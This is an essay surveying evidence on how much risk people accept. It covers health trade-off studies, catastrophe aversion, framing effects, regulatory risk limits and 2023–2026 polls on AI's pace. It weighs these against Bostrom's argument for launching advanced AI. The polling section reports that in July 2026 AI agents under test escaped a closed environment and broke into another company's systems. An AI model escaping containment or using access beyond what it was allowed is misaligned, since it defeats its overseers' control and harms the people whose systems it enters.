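Naming an ideal age requires no sacrifice. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports a National Geographic poll of 1,000 adults on what they would give up for ten more healthy years. A third would give up alcohol, but only 15% would give up their favourite food and 16% would retire later. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. People can be careless when answering such lists, and perhaps few pictured ten actual years. Health economists use two more careful methods to measure what people would sacrifice.

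The first is the standard gamble. Suppose a man has severe arthritis and ten years to live. A treatment would give him ten years of full health with probability p, and otherwise kill him at once. The interviewer varies p until the man has no preference between the treatment and his present condition. If that happens when p is 0.9, he would accept up to a 10% risk of death for the cure, and a year with arthritis counts as 0.9 of a healthy year.

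The second method, the time trade-off, involves no risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with arthritis. If the man says eight, he would give up two years of life to be well, and a year with arthritis counts as 0.8 of a year in full health. People often give a condition a higher value in the standard gamble, as he does, because they are more reluctant to risk dying now than to lose years at the end of their lives.

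Tsevat and colleagues (1998), whom Bostrom cites, used the time trade-off with 414 very old hospital patients. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. Fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet most refused to give up more than a month of the year to improve it. About 6% would have exchanged the whole year for two weeks or less in excellent health.

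The same reluctance to give up time could make very old people cautious about risking death for a benefit. Suppose a woman would give up at most one month of the coming year to have excellent health. If she treated a risk of death like an equivalent loss of time, she would accept at most a one-in-twelve risk (about 8%) for the same benefit. She might accept a much greater risk for twenty extra years, but the study did not ask about that.

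### The value of later years

The same methods can measure how quickly extra years lose their value. Suppose a woman with 40 years left can take a treatment that will either give her 80 years or kill her. If she values every year equally, she should accept a risk of death of up to 50%. If the second 40 years are worth less to her than the first, her limit is lower.

*Towards a Better QALY Model* (Abellán-Perpiñán et al., 2006) compared several formulas for predicting people's answers to time trade-off questions. In the most accurate one, the value of a length of life is proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.65. Under that formula, the woman would accept a 36% risk of death to double her remaining life, and she would still accept a 90% risk for 1,400 years.

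An exponent of 0.65 corresponds to a γ of 0.35, at the cautious end of Bostrom's range. He treats γ as a measure of risk aversion, but time trade-off questions involve no risk of death. The answers show how people value later years compared with earlier ones, but not how much they mind gambling with their lives. Someone who values her eightieth year highly may still refuse to risk the next forty years for it.

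Standard gambles do involve risk, but their results are harder to interpret because people often overweight small probabilities. Someone who refuses a 5% risk of death may care little about the extra years, or may be reacting to the 5% as if it were much larger. *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005) used methods designed to allow for this overweighting. That paper and the work of Abellán-Perpiñán's team concern health over ordinary lifespans, so applying either to 1,400 years is a very long extrapolation.

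### What seriously ill patients accept

Seriously ill people often accept a harsh treatment with a small chance of success. Slevin and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to Chemotherapy*, asked 100 people with newly diagnosed cancer what chance of a cure would make a gruelling course of chemotherapy worthwhile. Many would accept it for a 1% chance. People without cancer, including many doctors and nurses, generally wanted much better odds. Healthy people may therefore be poor judges of what they would accept if they were dying.

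Patients also volunteer for the first human trials of cancer drugs. Horstmann and colleagues (2005) reviewed 460 such trials, with almost 12,000 participants. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 11% of the patients assessed for response, while toxic effects killed about one participant in 200. Because the risk of being killed by the treatment was so low, joining a trial is weak evidence of whether the same patients would accept a 20% risk of immediate death. The volunteers were also self-selected, and some may have expected more benefit than the drugs could offer.

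A small study of lung cancer comes closer to Bostrom's surgery analogy. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer*, asked 14 patients to choose between shorter, safer lives and longer, riskier ones. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years than radiotherapy, but it carried a risk of dying from the operation. Some patients' answers implied that they should choose radiotherapy, because they put so much weight on the next few years. A surgeon who looked only at long-term survival would have recommended the wrong treatment for them, and a model that maximises life expectancy could be wrong for the same reason.

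Healthy people are more cautious about experimental medicine in general. In the National Geographic poll, a little over half said they would try at least one new longevity treatment if it did very well in early trials. But after learning that such treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% wanted trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly. The volunteers would bear most of the risk in those trials.

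### From one patient to everyone

The risk a woman would accept in her own operation is a poor guide to the risk she would want everyone to take. Like the heart attack patient in the taxi, she would have to consider what she wants for other people and whether she has the right to decide for them.

The risk she would accept for herself will often be higher than the risk she would accept for everyone, since her family survives if she dies in an ordinary operation. But it may be lower for a healthy woman of 30, who might refuse a 10% risk for her own sake and accept it for the sake of a dying son. The medical studies above don't measure this difference, because in all of them the person who takes the risk is also the person who might benefit.

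People are also unreliable judges of what others want. In the 2013 Pew survey, only 38% wanted the treatments for themselves, but 68% thought that most people would. Respondents may think other people are more afraid of death or more selfish than they are. Or perhaps some wanted the treatments but were embarrassed to say so, in which case true demand is higher than 38%. Donner and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be healthier during a long life than they would be themselves. Pew's figures don't show which of these explanations are correct.

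In Tsevat's study, the relatives and others who spoke for the patients also tended to misjudge them, and about a fifth were wrong by at least three months out of twelve. If people who know a patient well can be this wrong, a laboratory director has little reason to trust her intuitions about what eight billion strangers would risk.

### The old and the ill

In theory, people close to death have the most to gain from an early launch. Surveys are mixed on whether older people are keener on longer lives. In the 2013 Pew survey, 42% of adults under 50 wanted treatments to live to 120, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. Theos and the Faraday Institute's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), based on a survey of 5,153 people, also found that younger people were more likely to want to live forever if scientists could make it possible. Among men, 25% wanted this, compared with 12% of women.

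But young people do not consistently want longer lives than older people do. Among Americans under 30, the median ideal lifespan in 2013 was 85, lower than among older people. Nearly a fifth of the under-30s wanted to live no longer than 78, compared with 6% of people aged 65 and over. In a study of 715 students in four European countries, cited in *To Live or Die*, only 26% wanted to reach 100.

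Older people seem keener on treatments that sound practical. Public Policy Polling asked voters whether they would take anti-ageing drugs that were safe, affordable, effective and free of side effects. Among those aged 76 to 85, 76% said they definitely or probably would, compared with 37% of those aged 18 to 25, though the groups had only about 60 and 40 people respectively. In Singapore, willingness to take medicines that might "optimise health" also rose slightly with age, but the length of life people wanted did not. Willingness depended mainly on whether people thought the medicines would work, and was not linked to how long they wanted to live.

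In Pew's survey, 59% of respondents aged 65 and over said they would not want the treatments, so Herd's impression that the old never question the value of a longer life is too strong. But Pew did not tell them the treatments would make them young again, and an old person may reasonably refuse decades more of old age. In a study of about 900 American adults, 33% said they would take a pill that would keep them alive forever at their current age, 42% said they would not and the rest were unsure, according to Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill*. The Independent reports that the oldest group, whose average age was 88, would have preferred to stay at 42.

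What older people stand to gain also depends on how long they want to live. In the table above, the 65-year-old who hopes to reach 90 has almost the same undiscounted threshold as the 35-year-old, because she has only five more years to gain. Her age makes a large difference only if she wants to live far beyond 90.

The evidence about illness is thinner. Donner and colleagues found that interest in science was a much better predictor than health of who would switch to a longer life when promised youth. The cancer patients in Slevin's study were more willing than healthy people to accept a harsh treatment, but they wanted a cure for the disease that was killing them. A dying woman of 50 might take almost any drug for the chance to see her children grow up. If the drug might kill her children too, she could easily be among the first to refuse it.

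## How people judge risks of mass death

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people judge dangers that can kill many people, mostly using hazards such as nuclear power, traffic and epidemics. Their results bear on two assumptions in Bostrom's model. The first is that a risk has the same weight whether or not people have chosen it. The second is that a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is equal to the certain death of one person in ten.

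### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks Americans accept from accident records and economic data. For activities ranging from skiing to electric power, he compared the risk of death with the benefit in dollars per person. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they don't. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity twice as valuable.

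If that ratio held for AI, a woman who would choose to run an 11% risk of death for its benefits would tolerate a risk of only about 1 in 9,000 if others imposed it on her. But the ratio is unreliable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. Starr's curve for imposed risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for chosen risks. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them depends on the size of the benefit and is 1 where they cross. Starr also counted driving as an imposed risk, which is odd.

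The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, assuming that much of the economy would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got only about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, so this disagreement alone shifts the acceptable risk by as much as the whole difference he claimed to find between chosen and imposed risks.

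Behaviour also shows only what people put up with. A family that lives below a badly built dam may not know about the danger, or may have nowhere else to go. Otway and Cohen made a similar point about accident records, which show the real risks of an activity but not the risks people thought they were running. They still believed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important to what people accept. Starr was probably right about the direction of the difference, but his figure of 1,000 is unreliable.

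### Dread

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Some participants rated the risks and others the benefits. They gave 10 to the least risky or least beneficial item, 20 to anything twice as risky or beneficial, and so on. Everyone then said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable, or how much more dangerous it could become before society should act.

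Participants said in half of their answers that an activity should be safer, in 40% that its risk was acceptable, and in 10% that it could be riskier. They tended to tolerate more risk from activities they thought beneficial, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other.

Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether it is voluntary, whether it is new, and whether it kills many people at once. In a 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, Paul Slovic described two broad dimensions behind such ratings. People dread hazards that are catastrophic, fatal, hard to control and unfairly distributed. They regard hazards as unknown when the danger is new, delayed or invisible, or when scientists do not understand it. According to Slovic, the more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate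 it.

An AI that might kill everyone would presumably score about as high on dread as any hazard could. But dread may be a better guide to how dangerous something feels than to what people want done about it. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans online. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and people's dread now also reflected how involuntary a risk was. Participants rated nuclear power 5.3 and motor vehicles 2.6 on a seven-point scale of dread. Yet they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer and nuclear power only about two and a half times safer. They rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but, on average, wanted almost no change in the risk.

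The modest link between benefit and acceptable risk did not appear in this study either. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a large enough benefit would make people accept a dangerous AI, because the study had just 75 participants and none of its 30 items offered anything like centuries of life. It is also unclear whether AI's unfamiliarity would make it seem riskier. Participants judged newer hazards to be riskier, but they also judged hazards to be riskier when the people exposed to them knew the dangers well.

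In *Risk within reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society often gives too much weight to improbable but vivid dangers, to harm caused by acting rather than failing to act, and to technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. They think it does too little to reduce familiar risks that people choose, such as those from cars and diet. Launching an AI would be a deliberate act involving a very new technology, whereas deaths from old age during a delay are familiar. If Zeckhauser and Viscusi are right, people will tend to worry more about the launch than about the delay, whether or not that is justified.

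### One large accident or many small ones

Suppose a government can prevent either one accident that would kill 1,000 people or 1,000 accidents that would kill one person each. Either choice saves 1,000 lives. Someone who would rather prevent the large accident is catastrophe averse, meaning she thinks deaths are worse when they happen in a single event.

There are reasons to hold either preference. The president and vice president of the United States do not fly together, because the country would be in trouble if it lost both at once. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family should sometimes do the opposite. If a family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of which will crash, each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they divide themselves. If they each take a different plane, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If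 they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving, and if their plane crashes, none of them will be left to grieve.

Most experiments find that ordinary people are not catastrophe averse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies in which people made choices about risks to others. Thirteen suggest that people prefer to accept the risk of large accidents, three suggest that they prefer to avoid it, and three are mixed.

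In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to divide a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents. In a 1984 study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce accidents that kill one person than accidents that kill 300.

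Some of these answers may have more to do with fairness than with the number of deaths. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who were exposed to a fatal disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. Participants could give everyone a small dose, which left each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give half of them a double dose and the rest nothing. The expected number of deaths was ten in both cases. All but one of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally, probably because they considered it fairer, although it made a very high death toll slightly more likely.

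There is some evidence on the other side. Hubert and colleagues questioned 22 senior French officials and found strong aversion to large accidents, perhaps because the officials were responsible for public safety. Itaoka and colleagues found that people choosing between energy policies cared more about how many people a nuclear accident would kill than about how likely it was. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found the opposite for road accidents, estimating that people treated an accident that killed 100 as only about 48 times as bad as one that killed one person. People dread nuclear accidents far more than road accidents, so the type of hazard may matter more than the number of deaths.

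A disaster can also change how people react to risk. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) analysed a computer game in which 841 students chose houses in three villages. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck in one round out of a hundred and destroyed 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters were ten times as common but destroyed only 9% of the houses, so the risk to each house was the same in both risky villages. Players chose these two villages about equally often overall, but they were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. The players lost only points, but surveys found a similar reaction to a real disaster. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, people who lived near a nuclear plant in China judged an accident more likely and the risk less acceptable than before. An AI accident that killed thousands might therefore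 change public opinion more than any argument about human extinction.

These experiments suggest that Bostrom may be wrong to equate a risk that everyone shares with the certain death of some people. Contrary to what his critics might expect, many people would choose the shared risk, because they dislike condemning some people to die so that others can live. This fits the objection that killing 18.6% of humanity by lottery would be an atrocity. In an early study by Hammerton and colleagues, however, 100 of 118 participants were willing to sacrifice one person to spare a group of 100 from a 1% risk each. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred that everyone share the risk.

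These findings don't show that people would be relaxed about extinction, because most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths and only one of the 19 results involves more than 100,000. If Rheinberger's formula for road accidents held for eight billion deaths, each would count for about a fortieth as much as a death in an accident with one victim. That is hard to believe, and the formula was never meant for such numbers. Extinction also differs from ordinary disasters because it leaves no survivors to rebuild, and the surveys on extinction suggest that at least some people care a great deal about that.

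### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that people's willingness to gamble with lives can depend on how the choice is worded. They asked participants to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the first programme.

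Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time, 78% chose the gamble. The expected number of deaths is 400 in every case, but people were cautious when they read about lives saved and willing to take a risk when they read about deaths.

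Dozens of later studies have found the same pattern. In 2014, the Many Labs project tested the problem on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as strong as in the original study. The pattern weakens or disappears when people read a fuller description. In an experiment by James Druckman, about 68% of people chose the sure option when they read only about lives saved, 23% when they read only about deaths, and 43% when they read about both. David Mandel suggested that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, because they aren't told what happens to the other 400. He found no framing effect when people were told what would happen to everyone.

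The two sides in the debate about AI also describe the same choice in different ways. Someone who hears that "AI might kill us" is likely to think of the years she expects to live as something she already has, and to see a launch as a threat to them. Someone who hears that "we are all dying already" may think of her death as a certain loss unless AI prevents it. By analogy with the disease problem, she would probably be more willing to gamble. Häggström's taxi comparison encourages the first way of thinking, and Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery encourages the second.

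There are good reasons to doubt how well this inference carries over from the disease problem to AI. In the disease problem, both programmes have the same expected number of deaths, and everyone at risk faces the same immediate danger. But most people are decades away from dying of old age, and they may see a normal lifespan as what they are entitled to, not as a loss. If so, they would see little reason to gamble. The results of Druckman and Mandel also suggest that any slogan will have less effect once people have heard the other side. Only experiments that describe AI itself can show how large the effect is.

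People also do not generally think it wrong to gamble with many lives. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked participants what a ship's captain should do if 50 people were stranded in a storm. The captain could save exactly 45 of them, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Participants could answer that the captain had to choose the safe option, had to choose the risky one, or could choose either. The least popular answer was that the captain had to choose the safe option, and the same was true in a similar case about toxic gas in a factory.

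About half of Yeo's 400 participants failed an attention check, which left only 201 usable answers. The stranded people also need rescuing now, like the heart attack patient in the taxi, and some of them will die even if the captain chooses the safe option. So participants who would let the captain gamble might not let a laboratory gamble on behalf of healthy people.

### Reactors, the first bomb and colliders

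Regulators set very low limits on the risks that industries may impose on the public. A common figure is one in a million, which Econlib traces to the US Food and Drug Administration's efforts to find a number essentially equivalent to zero. Econlib notes that each of us has about that chance of dying in any given hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a similarly strict goal in 1986, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already faced, an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year.

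Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. Dutch guidelines for dangerous industrial sites have allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Rheinberger points out that many agencies give large accidents extra weight like this on the public's behalf, without evidence that the public wants them to.

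In Bostrom's standard case, the launch goes ahead at a risk of 18.6%, which is about 370,000 times the annual risk that the American goal allows for a reactor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because coal, gas or wind can replace a reactor, while perhaps nothing else can offer what AI does. But the limits still show how little danger regulators think a useful technology should be allowed to impose on people who live nearby.

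The public has sometimes had a say about nuclear power. The American commissioners, whom the president appoints, invited comments on a draft of their safety goals. In 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, which was already built. The no vote won with 50.5%, and the plant never opened. In Italy, more than 90% of voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima. These voters gave up a benefit to avoid a small chance of a large accident, although they could expect to get electricity elsewhere.

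Nobody asked the public about the first nuclear test, in July 1945, because the programme was secret. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and burn the surface of the Earth. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it, and so die out. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. He also said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, denied that there had ever been any such chance.

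With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is a large number for a test, but many more people were dying every day in the war that the bomb was meant to end, so a simple count of expected deaths could have justified a much higher limit. Compton's limit therefore suggests that he gave great weight to humanity's survival, at least in his own account many years later.

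Particle physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when critics suggested that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate, and they reported that theory ruled out such a disaster and that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, commissioned and published safety reviews before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, and court challenges failed to stop the project. The laboratories and the governments that funded them made the decisions without a public vote.

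The physicist Adrian Kent complained in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that some of these physicists had been too easily satisfied. One team had put the chance of disaster at Brookhaven below 1 in 50 million and called this reassuring. Kent noted that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. The team did not believe the true risk was close to this limit, but Kent's objection shows how strict a standard has to be when everyone's life is at stake.

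In both cases, the scientists went ahead because they believed the danger was practically zero. They did not argue that the benefits justified a risk of several per cent. Advocates of a dangerous AI programme who accept such a risk would need people to accept it too, which neither the bomb's designers nor the collider physicists asked them to do.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for accepting a large risk. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, yet voters in several democracies kept electing governments that retained their nuclear weapons. Many believed that giving up the weapons would make an attack more likely. People might accept a dangerous AI programme for the same reason if they thought a hostile country would otherwise build the technology first, even if they had no interest in living for centuries.

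### Compared with self-interest

On balance, these findings predict less acceptance of an AI gamble than a calculation of self-interest would. A launch would be a deliberate act that imposed a dreaded risk on people who had not chosen it. Each of these features tends to make people more cautious, and the calculation leaves them all out. Fear may increase the effect. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) found in *The influence of fear in decisions* that some people focus excessively on the worst outcome when a lottery includes a catastrophe. Someone who does this may refuse a risk of 1% even if her own interests, as the models count them, would favour accepting 10%.

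The number of deaths alone is a much weaker reason to expect caution, because most people in the experiments did not mind deaths more when they happened together. Some preferred a shared risk to the certain death of a few. The disease problem suggests that persuading people they are already in mortal danger may also make them more willing to gamble. This would probably work best with the old and the ill, whose danger is real and close. Most people are neither, and they are more likely to see a launch as a new danger than as a rescue.

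## Polls on AI risk and the pace people want

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By September, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and most Americans seemed to agree. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

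Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the break-in. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. Because of the unsure group, these results can't be compared exactly with September's, but there is no sign that the summer's events created the majority.

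People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it stopped. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option was a temporary stop to allow safety evaluation.

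Many people have no firm view on a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online in the four days to 20 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Almost a third were unsure or didn't answer, although 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown.

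Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slower pace. A voter who wants AI to slow down and America to stay ahead can have both only if China slows down too. If she doesn't expect that, she might support a programme she considers dangerous, much as many voters supported keeping nuclear weapons. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

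### The benefits people would give up

People who ask for a slower pace may not have thought about what they would lose. A poll by the research firm Public First for the news organisation Politico made the loss explicit. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that it should continue for the sake of significant further benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports results from six countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted development to continue.

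In the American part of the poll, 2,064 adults answered online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% chose a pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% didn't know. In the AP-NORC poll, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly and 27% were content with the present pace. Both groups would choose to continue, and together they make up 35%, which is more than the 31% who chose it here, so the promise of significant benefits may have persuaded hardly anyone.

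Other pollsters have offered respondents different alternatives to caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll of registered voters in which the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers the Axios Harris poll, in which the alternative was to move fast and risk mistakes.

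| Poll of Americans | Cautious option | Faster option | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks | Continue for significant benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development | Stay ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
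| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance quickly despite errors | 77% | 23% |

Support for speed was highest in the only poll that offered a benefit in return, though that poll's cautious option was also the most drastic. Few people would say they favour mistakes, so the large majorities in the last three rows are weak evidence of how much people would give up for safety.

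None of the four questions mentions much longer life or gives a probability of catastrophe, so they do not test Barnett's claim that people would accept a serious risk to avoid Alzheimer's disease or keep their parents alive. But many respondents must have had medical benefits in mind already. In a Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. However, a cure for cancer is a much smaller benefit than 1,400 years of life.

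Distrust may reduce the appeal of the prize further. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts a company has reason to doubt both its estimate of the danger and its promise to share a cure. They could refuse the gamble from the company but accept the same odds from a public health service.

### Questions from campaigners

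Organisations that campaign for limits on AI often find more support for a pause than Politico did. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds agreed with it. In Politico's poll that month, only 48% of Americans chose a pause.

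Part of the gap comes from people who made no choice. Among those who did choose in Politico's poll, 61% preferred a pause. Politico's respondents also had to weigh the pause against significant benefits, while people asked about the bill learn from its description that rules and safety will follow. They can approve of such rules without having decided what they would give up for them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled development of powerful AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe. At least a third must have supported both. Those two answers are consistent if people want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but some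 respondents may agree with anything that sounds careful.

Wording can also lead people to a particular answer. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress paid for a question asking 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", with biological weapons and blackmail among the examples. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes and 17% said no. Because the question said "could", respondents only had to think dangerous uses were possible to say yes, and the examples gave them a reason to think so.

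Offering a third option can also change a poll's result. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative they saw. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, gave a likely reason two years earlier in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. He said people don't see stopping AI as an option but think it risky to give the industry free rein, so they overwhelmingly choose continued development with guardrails. This suggests a real preference for regulation, but people often choose a middle option when both ends sound extreme.

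A comparison from April 2023 gives some idea of how much neutral wording affects support for a pause. After technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) put a similar question to 2,444 adults and found 51% support and 25% opposition. Its question said only that "some" leaders had signed, while one of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000 had, and it included the views of leaders who disagreed. But one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition, and support was still 60%, so the rest of the wording or the choice of respondents may explain the difference.

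### What has changed since 2023

A large majority of Americans already wanted to slow AI down three years before the Hugging Face break-in. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports another of the institute's polls, from September 2023, in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. These voters knew nothing of the systems of 2026, so either they foresaw the danger or most people prefer to be careful with any powerful technology they do not control.

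Americans seem to have become more pessimistic about AI, but the polls that suggest this asked different questions. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 53% expected more harm. Different questions can produce gaps this large within a single year. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected more good than harm.

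Repeating the same question gives a better measure of change. The share of Australians who thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Changes over shorter periods are small. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. Quinnipiac's figures for good and harm in daily life hardly changed between March and September, although the break-in at Hugging Face happened in between.

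### How likely people think a catastrophe is

The share of Americans who say that AI is likely to destroy humanity varies widely between surveys. It was 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, but 27% in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In Politico's American sample, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

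Other answers in the same poll give good reason to distrust the 53% figure. Of the respondents, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it would likely become too intelligent for people to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. Some may have imagined an AI clever enough to escape control without being cleverer than people, but it seems more probable that many respondents call any future they can picture "somewhat likely".

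Polls that ask for a number have a different problem, because a few very high answers can raise the average a lot. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the average is almost 10%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero.

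Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked people to rate the chance of extinction from AI in words rather than percentages. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer, and only 22% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within fifty years. The later question covered a longer period, but the difference also suggests that people give higher estimates in percentages than in words. Someone who thinks extinction is slightly likely may write 15% without considering how large a risk that is.

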